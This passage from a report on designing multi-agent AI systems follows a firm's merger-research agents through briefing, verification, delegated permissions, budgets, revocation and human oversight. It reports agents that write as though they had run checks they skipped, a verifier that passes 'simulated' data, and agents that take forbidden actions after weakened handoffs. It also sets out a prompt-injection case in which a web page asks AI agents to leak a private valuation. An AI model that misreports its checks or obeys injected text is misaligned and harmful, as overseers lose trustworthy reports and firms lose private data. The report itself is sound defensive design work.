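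The firm could start by choosing a strong model for the orchestrator, because that agent divides the job, resolves contradictions and writes the final report. A weak orchestrator might accept a persuasive but wrong savings estimate from a stronger subagent, and the firm would lose much of the control it wanted from a hierarchy. The operations agent should also run on a strong model, since its estimate is critical and hard to verify. Cheaper models can probably search the news and filings if they return exact quotations that the orchestrator can check.

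The firm could test this arrangement with only four combinations, by keeping the strong orchestrator and operations agent and comparing cheap and strong models in the two search roles. The traces would show whether the cheap agents missed documents that the strong ones found. *TeamBench* (2026) tries three models in three roles, which takes 27 combinations and, at 25 tasks each, 675 runs.

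## Briefing a subagent and checking its work

The filings agent starts its part of the merger report with an empty context window. It hasn't seen the analyst's question or the news about the warehouses, so it depends on the brief, the text the orchestrator sends with an assignment. The orchestrator also lacks context when the answer comes back, because it usually hasn't read the filings.

### A poor brief and a better one

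Suppose the orchestrator writes only this (the example uses invented details):

> Check the filings for anything important about the warehouses.

The filings agent opens the buyer's latest annual report, finds that the company owns 40 warehouses, and returns that fact with a link. But four months after publishing the report, the buyer sold 25 of them to a property company and leased them back, which it disclosed in a separate filing. The agent didn't look for later filings because the orchestrator hadn't explained that ownership mattered. The operations agent then assumes that the buyer can sell any warehouse the competition authority chooses. The savings estimate is therefore wrong, even though a supervisor who reads the trace will find that every agent followed its instructions.

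The scoring guide in *SwarmBench* lists "check this" as an example of a vague assignment, and rewards tasks that are concrete, bounded and actionable. A better brief might look like this:

| Part | Text for the filings agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | List the buyer's warehouses and find out whether it owns or leases each one today. |
| Purpose | The competition authority wants the buyer to sell warehouses. The operations agent needs to know which ones it can sell. |
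| Background | The news agent found 12 sites that the authority has named (list and link attached). Newspapers describe all 12 as owned, but nobody has checked this. |
| Inputs | On EDGAR, the latest annual report and everything the buyer has filed since. |
| Limits | Use public filings only. Do not contact either company or estimate savings. |
| Form of the answer | One row per warehouse: location; owned, leased or not stated; end of lease; exact quotation; link. List any filing you could not open. |
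| Effort | At most 20 searches and 40,000 tokens. |
| Stop and ask | If two filings disagree, if the annual report gives only totals, or if half the tokens are gone and you have found fewer than six of the 12 sites. |

Allowing "Not stated" as an answer gives the agent an alternative to guessing. Knowing the purpose helps it recognise something the orchestrator didn't think to ask for, such as a lease that the buyer can't transfer without the landlord's consent. Tomašev and colleagues would also specify how often the agent reports progress and what proof of its abilities it must supply. Progress reports are useful if the job takes hours, and proof of ability is useful if the agent belongs to an outside vendor.

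An orchestrator can easily leave the purpose and background out of a brief because it already has them in its own context. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that subagents given only a simple instruction tend to search aimlessly or investigate facts the main agent has already confirmed. The paper's instructions to the main agent therefore require it to explain why the subtask matters, what it has established, what is still uncertain and what it has already tried. On 200 hard web research questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without subagents, 50.0 with a bare tool for calling them, and 57.7 with the full instructions. But the full instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more often and required subagents to cite sources, so better briefs may explain only part of the gain. Chance may also explain some of it, since the test had only 200 questions.

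Whether an agent should stop and ask depends partly on what a question costs. Suppose that repairing a wrong answer costs $20, a question to the orchestrator costs $3, and asking always solves the problem. If *p* is the agent's chance of succeeding without help, it should ask when 20(1 − *p*) is more than 3, or when *p* is below 85%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) develops this kind of rule for an agent that updates its estimate of *p* while it works, and shows that the best threshold changes over time. In a first test, letting a small coding model hand a task to a larger one before finishing its answer worked better, at equal cost, than deciding after the answer was complete. Larger models may be harder to help this way if they are too confident in their work, so specific triggers like those in the table are probably safer than "ask if you are unsure".

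### How intent gets lost

An orchestrator can have a complete description of what the analyst wants and still fail to pass it on. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 models write instructions for a whole group of agents. For one pair of handoff instructions, the models on average left out the necessary text 8% to 10% of the time and sent it to an agent with a different role 24% to 27% of the time. In a similar group, they sent it to the wrong agent less often but left it out more often, up to 17% of the time.

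These omissions can make the finished work worse. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator built AI applications by delegating coding and other work to subagents. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but didn't pass it on. Among applications for reviewing compliance with rules, the builds with a missing detail averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. The affected jobs may also have been harder, so the missing detail may not explain the whole gap. The orchestrator's instructions already required it to include relevant context, but they evidently weren't specific enough.

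The orchestrator can also add false information. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models lists of facts to find, such as the release years of books or the growth rates of economies. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web. In another, an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to a subagent running the same model. Both set-ups averaged 77% accuracy on older facts. On facts from after the models' training, the single agent averaged 75% and the orchestrator 66%, or 64% if it could choose when to delegate.

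One reason was that the orchestrators guessed what unfamiliar titles referred to. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015, but this was the wrong answer to the user's question. The book questions were ambiguous because they listed titles without identifying them as books. A single agent could correct a wrong guess when it saw the search results, but the orchestrator saw only the subagent's final answer.

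The losses varied a lot between models. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 35% on recent growth rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 68% to 73%. Newer models may guess less, but an orchestrator will always have to brief subagents on things it hasn't looked up.

This complicates the advice to give subagents plenty of background, because background the orchestrator has made up is worse than none. The better brief for the filings agent partly addresses this problem by separating what the news agent found from what nobody has checked. The orchestrator could also include the analyst's question word for word, so the subagent can compare it with the assignment.

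Information also gets lost when subagents report back. When a website refused access to a page, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate. A single agent can see which page failed and try another, while an orchestrator has this information only if the subagent reports it. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report such failures, but this helped only to a limited extent.

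### Summaries of summaries

Longer chains make these losses worse. Anthropic compares them to the game of telephone, in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it from one to the next. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. The study compared one agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with eight agents that played one round each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. Agents nearly always succeeded when the games' designers wrote the rules in a note of that length, so 300 characters were enough to convey them.

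All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds. The chain's later performance was missing 19% to 48% of what the single agent had learned, depending on the model.

Liu then looked for the cause in the ten games where each of three models lost most. A new agent that received the complete record of earlier rounds did about as well as one that had played them, so changing agents wasn't the problem. The two strongest models improved most when the writer of each note could read the complete record instead of just the previous note and one new round. This recovered 70% and 82% of the loss, even though the notes were still only 300 characters long. A weaker model recovered 40%, and across all 56 games, one of the strongest models recovered about 60%.

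This loss is easy to explain when a rule takes several rounds to work out. The first agent sees a clue but doesn't recognise it, so it leaves it out of the note, and later agents can't combine it with their own clues. Telling one of the models to keep a list of what it had confirmed or ruled out hardly helped. Longer notes did help, probably because they had space for unexplained observations. The games were artificial, so the size of the loss may not carry over to merger research. But saving complete traces only takes storage, so if the filings agent has its own subagents, the firm should save their traces and let the orchestrator consult them when it writes the final report.

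A condition can also weaken as agents pass it on, even if each agent still mentions it. Suppose the filings agent writes, "Do not use the savings estimate until someone confirms which warehouses the buyer owns." The orchestrator shortens this to "Ownership still to be confirmed", and the agent writing the report includes the estimate with a footnote.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how conditions weaken in handoffs, using invented office tasks in which an approval was missing. One model correctly identified the problem, another rewrote the finding as a handoff, and a third chose an action. When the handoff left the approval for an unnamed person to obtain later, the condition lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the third model took the forbidden action in 60.8%. After repeated summarising, the condition lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and the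 third model took the forbidden action in 31.9%. The condition never lost its force when the researchers passed it on in full.

These figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work, because the researchers chose kinds of rewriting that might cause it and had the third model treat only an explicit block as a reason to stop. Their test of a repair is more useful. They took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added four items: an order to stop, the missing condition, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the third model to check for authorisation instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the handoffs damaged for any later agent that relied on them.

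### Why a subagent may not object

The filings agent might notice that a brief makes no sense, but that helps only if it objects. Tomašev and colleagues use two ideas from human organisations to explain why it may not object.

An authority gradient is a difference in experience or authority so large that it hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have since applied it to medicine. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give an incomplete instruction, as the orchestrator did in the poor brief. The junior person may see a problem and say nothing. A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that people carry out without scrutiny once they have accepted someone's authority. A language model's zone is wide because it generally complies with any request that its safety training and standing instructions don't rule out, so agents in a long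 delegation chain may each pass on a misunderstanding that none of them has examined.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests how both might look in practice. In 68 failed runs, the trace contained evidence against a mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. In 41 of them, no agent mentioned the evidence, which resembles a zone of indifference. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway, which is closer to what an authority gradient would produce. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven. The study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time. Also, not all the mistakes came from a superior's instructions.

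Stojanovska and colleagues describe a failure that started with a mistaken instruction. GPT-5, the orchestrator, told a subagent to find the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913 as the film's year, and GPT-5 accepted the answer.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested deference more directly. Five agents worked on medical cases in turn, and the third gave a biased recommendation. The group made no errors when the last two agents were told nothing special about the third. When their prompts emphasised its experience, the group was always wrong, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities make mistakes. The extreme change suggests that the cases were unusually clear-cut, but the result is still a good reason not to describe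 the orchestrator to its subagents as a senior expert.

Authority can also make the orchestrator ignore a subagent that is right. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models didn't defer to status unrelated to the task, but an explicit statement of authority changed their behaviour substantially and might make them resist correction. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' traces, a subagent gave the correct year for a book, and the orchestrator rejected the answer because it remembered a later year. Such rejections affected at most 0.3% of correct answers. Orchestrators more often sent the same question out again after receiving a correct answer, 6% to 9% of the time.

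Tomašev and colleagues suggest training agents to recognise ambiguous requests and challenge them. Until that works reliably, the firm could require the filings agent to list any evidence against the brief in a separate field of its answer. An empty field wouldn't prove that the agent had looked for such evidence, but the orchestrator would no longer miss an objection because it was buried in a long answer.

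### Ways to check the result

The easiest checks are tests that ordinary software can run. A short program can confirm that the filings agent's table has a row for each of the 12 sites, that every link opens and that the totals add up. It can't detect that a correctly formatted date belongs to the wrong lease. For work by outside agents, Tomašev and colleagues also propose cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly on particular data. A vendor could prove that it had done the agreed calculation, but not that the calculation's assumptions were sensible.

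Comparing the answer with its sources catches many of the errors that tests miss. The orchestrator opens each link, looks for the quotation and reads the text around it. On one benchmark, the main agent in Lan and colleagues' system opened web pages more than twice as often as it searched, apparently because it was following up its subagents' citations. This check works well for invented or misread facts but badly for omissions. In the poor-brief example, the annual report does describe the 40 warehouses as owned, so the orchestrator would find the quotation and approve it.

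If the subagent claims to have done the comparison itself, someone should look at the trace. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes agents that plan a check, skip it, and then write as though they had done it. If the filings agent writes "after verification" but never opened the later filings, its list of tool calls will show this.

A separate verifier agent can judge things that a fixed program can't, such as whether a quotation supports the conclusion. Anthropic recommends verifiers but warns that they tend to approve work after only one or two tests pass. It advises builders to require the full set of tests and to include inputs that should fail. A verifier can also ignore a problem it has noticed. In one run described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

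According to Anthropic, a verifier needs only the work and clear criteria for success. This makes verifiers easy to set up, but the criteria often come from the same orchestrator that wrote the brief. If the orchestrator left later filings out of the brief, the verifier probably won't look for them either. The firm can reduce this risk by running the verifier on a different company's model and giving it the analyst's original question.

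Another option is to run the task several times and take the majority answer. If three attempts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. But three copies of the filings agent with the same poor brief would probably all read the annual report and agree on 40. Agreement can even make matters worse if the agents influence one another. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu and Qu (2026) in which all the members of a safety panel received the same wrong cues from peers, and their majority vote raised a false alarm about every harmless item.

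Human reviewers can catch a different kind of error. The analyst knows what the question was meant to achieve and can see when a well-sourced report doesn't serve that purpose. But people are slow and won't reread ten years of filings. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that reviewers develop a zone of indifference of their own, especially if the system asks for approval too often. They suggest letting routine work through and asking people for a written justification when a decision is important or uncertain. The analyst could justify approving the savings estimate in writing and leave the lease dates to the orchestrator.

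### How much a checker adds

Suppose the merger report has five parts and each has a 95% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Now add a checker that catches 70% of errors and has those parts redone once. For the moment, assume that it never rejects correct work and that a second attempt is as reliable as the first. A part is then right either immediately or after the checker catches an error and the second attempt succeeds:

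0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.983.

The chance that all five are right rises to 0.983⁵, or about 92%. The checker misses nearly a third of the errors but still prevents almost two-thirds of the failures.

Checking helps much less if the checker shares the worker's mistakes. Suppose half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents have, such as counting one-off property sales as annual savings. The checker misses those errors and catches 70% of the rest, or 35% of the total. A second attempt may also repeat the original mistake, since the same agent is working from the same brief.

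| Situation | One part right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95.0% | 77% |
| Checker catches 70% of errors | 98.3% | 92% |
| Checker shares half of the worker's mistakes | 96.7% | 84% |
| Same, and second attempts succeed only half the time | 95.9% | 81% |
| Checker shares all of the worker's mistakes | 95.0% | 77% |

In the last row, the firm pays for a checker and gets nothing except more confidence in the report.

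Mistakes that all five parts share have a different effect. If one misunderstanding ruins all five parts 5% of the time and they are otherwise correct, the complete report is right 95% of the time, far more often than with independent errors. But when the misunderstanding occurs, every part is wrong, and the orchestrator can't discover the problem by comparing the parts because they all agree.

If the checker from the second row also rejects 10% of correct parts, some of those parts will be wrong after the second attempt, and the chance of a completely correct report falls from 92% to 90%. The extra work is a bigger problem, since nearly three-quarters of the parts the checker sends back were already correct.

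The firm can estimate a checker's catch rate by planting errors in old reports. If it plants 100 and the checker finds 70, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 61% and 79%. This test will tend to overestimate the checker's overall catch rate, because it's easier to plant a wrong date than a misunderstanding that the worker and checker share. The firm should also run the checker on past reports that contain real mistakes, including some that people discovered only after the merger had closed or collapsed.

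## Granting authority and keeping control

The better brief in the last section contained instructions for the filings agent to use only public filings, contact neither retailer and stop at 40,000 tokens. If the firm has also given that agent an email account and a payment card, only the model's tendency to follow instructions keeps it from writing to the retailers or buying data. A permission is stronger than an instruction because separate software, such as the payment system, checks each request and rejects any that break a rule.

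South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that limits written in ordinary language are too imprecise to be the only safeguard, since the meaning of a phrase like "sensitive data" depends on the context. They would still let users describe the limits in ordinary language. A language model would then translate the description into formal rules about files, websites and tools, and the user would correct the rules before they take effect. The rules would then hold even if somebody tricked the agent. They leave open how reliably a model makes that translation.

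Formal rules work better for controlling access to resources than for defining tasks. Software can easily enforce "read this folder but change nothing", but it has no simple way to enforce "use this folder only to estimate savings". The firm therefore needs to state the purpose in the brief as well as set the permission.

### What passes down the chain

Each time an agent delegates, somebody has to settle who is acting and for whom (identity), what the recipient may do (permission), with which data and how much money (scope), until when (expiry), and who can withdraw the authority early (revocation). For part of the merger report, the answers might look like this:

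| | Orchestrator | Filings agent | Subagent for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The analyst | The orchestrator, on the analyst's behalf | The filings agent, on the analyst's behalf |
| May do | Read, buy data, write the report | Read, buy data | Read, buy data |
| Scope | EDGAR, the news, a data vendor, the firm's valuation files | EDGAR and the data vendor | The target's records on EDGAR and at the vendor |
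| Data budget | $500 | $200 | $80 |
| Expires | Friday, 6 pm | Thursday, 6 pm | Wednesday, 6 pm |
| Who can revoke it | The analyst | The analyst or the orchestrator | Anyone higher in the chain |

When an agent delegates part of its task, it passes on only the authority that part requires, so authority narrows with each delegation. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation.

A subagent should never hold more permission than its delegator. Suppose the firm bars the orchestrator from sending email but lets the filings agent send it. The orchestrator can then get around the ban by writing "ask the target's press office about the leases" in the filings agent's brief. If every subagent stays within its delegator's limits, the firm can read the orchestrator's permissions and know the most that the whole group can do, however many subagents the orchestrator starts.

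Specialists seem to break this rule because authority to use a tool is separate from authority to grant its use. In the customer service hierarchy that Yang and Shi tested, for example, the orchestrator couldn't access the database, and a subagent made every call. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which determine what an agent may grant to others. With these, an orchestrator could grant access to EDGAR without having that access itself. When judging the risk, the firm should still count everything the orchestrator can grant as the orchestrator's own, because a manipulated orchestrator could use it all through subagents.

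Cryptography can enforce this narrowing. In one common design, an agent can add restrictions to a credential before passing it on, but if it removes an earlier restriction, the signature no longer matches and services reject the credential. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that such methods stop later delegation from enlarging a permission but don't correct the original scope, which a model may have chosen badly.

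### Dividing the $500

The analyst allows $500 for paid data. The orchestrator gives $200 to the filings agent, $150 to the operations agent and $50 to the news agent, and keeps $100 in reserve. The filings agent passes $80 to each of its two subagents and keeps $40.

Money needs a stricter rule than reading does. If three agents may all read the same file, none of them uses it up. But if the orchestrator copies its own limit into three credentials, each subagent may spend $500, which is no more than its delegator may spend, and together they can spend $1,500. For an agent with budget *b*, the rule therefore has to be

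own spending + all budgets passed on ≤ *b*.

For the filings agent, this gives 40 + 80 + 80 = 200. When we add the inequalities for all the agents, every budget below the top cancels out, because it appears once as an amount passed on and once as a limit. Total spending therefore can't exceed $500, however long the chain becomes.

Suppose the subagent for the target finds a lease archive that costs $120. The subagent has only $80, but the filings agent can add its own unspent $40. If the archive costs $150 instead, the filings agent has to ask the orchestrator for another $30 from the reserve. Only the analyst can raise the total above $500.

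Fixed shares leave some money idle, so the firm might prefer a shared budget. But with $60 left, two agents could check the balance at the same moment, each see enough money, and each buy a $50 data set. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for transactions by people, organisations and agents. The protocol prevents this overspending by checking the limit and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. Only then does it issue a credential, which works for a single purchase. The first agent's reservation would leave $10, so the second agent's would fail. The protocol also checks a limit per transaction, so the analyst could rule out any single purchase above, say, $100.

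These limits don't work if the agents themselves keep count. South and colleagues similarly argue that, when an agent books flights, it's safer to leave the user's card with a booking service that enforces the spending limit than to put the card details and a budget in the prompt.

### Taking authority back

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire, because nobody has to remember to revoke it. For sensitive systems, Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting access only when an agent needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. Credentials can expire before a long task is finished, so the firm also needs a way to renew them without making access permanent.

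Revoking a credential is harder, because many services check only its signature and expiry time and so accept it until it expires. If the credential lasts an hour, the agent may keep its access for up to an hour after the firm revokes it. In the design by South and colleagues, a credential can include an address where a service can check whether it is still valid. Checking at every call adds a little delay, but a revocation then takes effect at the next call.

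Revocation also has to apply to the right agents. If the analyst cuts off the filings agent, its two subagents should lose their access too. But suppose the filings agent and the operations agent share a third agent that buys data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that treats delegation as a network of links. Revoking one link leaves a shared agent's access in place as long as another independent path still authorises it, so the data buyer could continue to work for the operations agent.

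If a firm suspects that someone has taken over an agent, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, advises deleting the agent's identity from every connected system as well as revoking its current credentials. Otherwise a system may later issue the agent new ones. Neither step stops the program that runs the agent, undoes a purchase or recovers a file the agent has already sent. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that revoke credentials throughout the chain when an agent behaves suspiciously, which would at least avoid waiting for a person to notice.

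### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use them for the wrong party. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, a term Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. In his example, a compiler (a program that prepares other programs to run) had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

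Agents built on language models are especially prone to this because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. Suppose a web page about the merger contains a request, addressed to AI agents, for the firm's private valuation of the target. The news agent can't access the valuation files, but it copies the request into its summary. The operations agent, which has those files and can write to the data vendor and other outside parties, mistakes the request for part of its assignment and sends the valuation out. Every credential used is valid, and the logs record only permitted actions.

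Checking identities more carefully wouldn't help, since the operations agent's credential identifies it correctly. In Hardy's example, the system could have checked whether the user, as well as the compiler, had permission to write to the file. That check works less well here, because the operations agent receives the request from a legitimate colleague and nothing identifies the web page's author as the source of the request.

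The firm can limit the damage by keeping three things apart: text from strangers, private files, and ways to send information out. The news agent already has no private files. The operations agent could buy data by choosing items from a fixed catalogue, so it would have nowhere to write free text. The orchestrator in the table above is the most exposed agent, because it reads the news agent's summaries, holds the valuation files and can contact the vendor. It doesn't need to buy anything itself, so the firm could let it grant other agents access to the vendor but not use that access itself.

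### What the standards record

A service can apply these limits only if it knows which agent is calling and for whom. According to South's white paper, many logs don't distinguish an agent's call from one the user makes directly. If the log records only that the analyst downloaded 400 filings at 3 am, nobody can tell whether an agent did it, or which one.

South and colleagues address this with three signed records, called tokens. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account in another, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to prove who the person is. The analyst signs in and receives a user token, then registers the agent, whose own token identifies it and may describe its abilities and limitations. Finally, the analyst signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and can list the agent's goal and scope, an expiry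 time, and an address for logging what the agent does. The data vendor can check all three tokens before answering a request.

This records a person's delegation to an agent fairly completely, but it is less useful for recording what the agent delegates in turn. In the white paper, published nine months later, South still lists chains of subagents as an unsolved problem because they lack a clear mechanism for narrowing scope at each step. He finds that existing standards work well when one company controls both the agents and the tools and the user is present. They may fall short when agents work across company boundaries, run unattended for hours or serve several people with different permissions.

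The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group has since worked on permissions for agents, and approved two drafts in June (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers how an agent that lacks a permission can request access or approval. If an agent tries to make a payment above a threshold, the system that applies the rules can reply that a manager must approve the payment, instead of refusing it. The agent keeps a reference to the request. Once the manager approves it, the system applies the rules again before any money moves, because circumstances may have changed. The other draft covers the permissions that an agent needs to call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Both are still drafts, and a record that a manager approved a payment doesn't show whether the manager understood it.

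The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents that may have different owners. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. Each task has its own identifier, and an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its skills and the permissions they require. The card's owner can sign it, and a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card. The client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that signed it, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*.

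A2A also lets an agent pause for authorisation. Suppose the firm's filings agent delegates a task to the data vendor's agent, which then needs approval to open a paid archive. The vendor's agent marks its task as waiting, and the filings agent and then the orchestrator can do the same, until the request reaches the analyst. Ghumare warns against sending the credential back through the same messages, since every agent in the chain could read it.

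The protocol doesn't define what the analyst's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that an A2A request has no field for the operation the sender wants. The receiving agent infers the operation from prose, so a program that enforces rules by operation name has nothing to check. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents and has an interest in pointing out the gap, but *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, also concludes that A2A leaves identity and authorisation decisions to other protocols.

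AGNTCY suggests adding such a field, provided it can only narrow the sender's existing permissions. If it could widen them, a sender could gain authority just by claiming it. AGNTCY's own software lets administrators list the tools an agent may call and mark some of them as needing approval. The software doesn't yet issue permissions that are limited to a single task and expire when it ends.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents inside a company. The project would cover how to identify agents, manage their permissions, delegate authority to them from named users, keep logs, and track the origin of the prompts and data they act on. Tracking origin might help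 with the confused deputy problem, because a service could treat a request differently if it began on a public web page.

The document is a draft concept paper with more questions than rules. One is how to give an agent only the access it needs if nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The initial project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on NIST's next steps that Galluzzo is due to give in November.

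The firm can already combine company accounts, short-lived credentials and detailed logs for its own three agents, but it has to use a contract to settle what the standards leave open for the vendor's agent.

### Where a person can step in

Permissions limit what the agents can do. Within those limits, the analyst may still want to monitor the work, approve an action, change the goal or stop the work. How the agents are arranged determines where the analyst can do so.

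| | Independent agents | Hierarchy | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Three unconnected traces | The orchestrator's plan and summaries, with the subagents' traces for detail | The traces and messages of all three | The orchestrator's trace and the direct messages |
| Approve | At each agent's tools | At the orchestrator, if subagents can't act without it | At each agent's tools, or at a shared gateway | At the orchestrator and wherever subagents can act together |
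| Change the goal | Restart each agent | Tell the orchestrator, which reissues the assignments | Tell every agent | Tell the orchestrator, then check for old instructions in direct messages |
| Stop | Stop each agent | Stop the orchestrator and every running subagent | Stop every agent | Stop the orchestrator and every running subagent |

The firm chose a hierarchy because it gives the analyst one main checkpoint. The analyst can change the question from "will the merger close?" to "should we sell our shares now?" with one message to the orchestrator, but stopping the system takes more care. If the analyst shuts down only the orchestrator, subagents that have already started may keep running and spend money on findings that no agent will assemble into a report.

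Because the orchestrator is the checkpoint, someone who manipulates it can direct every subagent through briefs that look legitimate, and language models seldom question such briefs. The analyst may not notice, because the analyst's view of the job also comes from the orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues add that a central orchestrator is also a single point of failure. The firm should therefore limit the orchestrator's own permissions and collect logs directly from EDGAR, the vendor and the payment system, so that the analyst can compare them with the orchestrator's reports.

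In a longer chain, the analyst may not be able to see the last agent, because the vendor's agent might hire another company's agent without revealing it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is accurate, so the firm would rely on the vendor's ability to supervise.

Peer agents can't enforce limits on each other. The operations agent may object when the news agent overspends, but it can't block the purchase. The limits have to be built into each agent's credentials or the environment the agents share. A common method is a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. A separate service checks each call against the rules, and the gateway then carries it out or refuses it. This lets the firm centralise enforcement without putting an agent in charge,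 and the analyst can stop most outside activity by closing the gateway.

A gateway controls only what passes through it in a form it can interpret. South's white paper warns that agents that use a web browser as a person does can bypass controls on ordinary software requests. The gateway might receive a series of clicks instead of a request it can identify as a purchase. Peers can also keep exchanging messages after the gateway closes, so the analyst still has to stop the three programs.

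In a hybrid, a subagent can receive conflicting instructions. The orchestrator may tell the operations agent to assume that the buyer keeps its warehouses, while the news agent sends a message telling it to assume they will be sold. The firm can settle most such cases beforehand by treating messages between subagents as information rather than instructions. The operations agent may use the news in its estimate or ask the orchestrator about it, but only the orchestrator can change its assignment or permissions. Direct messages can also lead to a confused deputy, since the news agent could ask the operations agent for a private file that the news agent can't open.

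### How many approvals one person can handle

Suppose the firm expands to follow many mergers and runs 40 subagents. If each asks for approval six times an hour and each request takes a minute, the work comes to

40 × 6 × 1 = 240 minutes an hour,

or four full-time reviewers. One reviewer's span of control would be just ten subagents. Even four reviewers wouldn't really be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and agents would wait in a queue whenever several came at once. If the firm wants its reviewers busy no more than 80% of the time, it needs five.

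Now suppose that 5% of the actions are irreversible, such as buying data or sending an email, and that subagents ask only about those. The reviewers then get 12 requests an hour, which take 12 minutes in total. A single reviewer could instead spend up to five minutes on each, long enough to read the surrounding trace.

The extra time probably matters as much as the saving in staff, since reviewers grow careless when they get too many requests. South's white paper predicts that people will face thousands of requests as agents multiply. According to *AI Identity*, even CIBA, a standard that can send approval requests to a person's phone, can't keep up with how fast autonomous agents act.

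Asking less often is safe only if the firm sorts the actions correctly. Of the 240 actions an hour, 12 are irreversible and 228 are not. If the sorting rule misses 10% of the irreversible ones, 1.2 an hour go ahead without review, or nearly ten in an eight-hour day. If it also flags 5% of the reversible ones, the reviewer gets about 11 needless requests an hour alongside 11 necessary ones. About half of the requests are then for harmless actions, which encourages the carelessness the firm wanted to avoid.

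The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose a minute of review costs $1, and an irreversible action that nobody reviews does $10,000 of damage 1% of the time, for an average loss of $100. If a reviewer would catch every harmful case, asking for review is worthwhile whenever the chance that an action is irreversible exceeds 1%. If a tired reviewer would catch only half, the threshold is 2%. With costs like these, the firm should accept quite a few needless requests.

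Sorting is difficult because an action's name doesn't reveal its effects. Saving a file is easy to undo, unless the folder automatically shares its contents with clients. Two actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Reading the valuation files and searching the web change nothing, but a search query that contains the valuation discloses it permanently. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session so that it can reject forbidden combinations, which a check on one action at a time would miss.

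A spot check can miss irreversible actions. If the firm examines 200 unreviewed actions and finds no irreversible ones, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. With some 228 unreviewed actions an hour, that would mean more than three irreversible ones an hour, a quarter of all irreversible actions. The firm should therefore also check the worst that each of its tools could do. South and colleagues suggest a useful default, which is to require approval for anything that the rules neither allow nor forbid.

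The reviewer also needs enough information to judge the request. A request that reads only "Approve purchase, $90?" is almost impossible to judge. AGNTCY recommends showing both the original objective and the specific action, because neither is enough alone. For the merger report, the request could state that the subagent for the target is asking to buy a $90 lease archive to find out which warehouses the target owns, and that $210 of the analyst's $500 remains.

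## Coordinating agents that have no common manager

The firm can correct or stop its own agents through the orchestrator, but not other companies' agents. If the data vendor, both retailers and a rival investor also use agents, the orchestrator can ask those agents for something or reject what they offer, but it can't assign them work or change their instructions. A builder may also leave some agents inside one company without a manager, for example so that they can explore freely. In both situations, the agents need another way to avoid duplicating work, combine what they know and settle disagreements.

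| Method | What agents learn from one another | How the group reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared forum or workspace | Messages, files and partial results | Often without a joint decision, since each agent acts on what it finds |
| Debate and voting | Opinions and the reasons for them | A majority, or some other required share of the votes |
| Prices | What each agent will pay or accept | Each agent accepts or declines offers, and the trades settle who gets what |
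| Agreed rules | What the others will do in a given situation | The agents or their builders choose a rule in advance, and everyone applies it |

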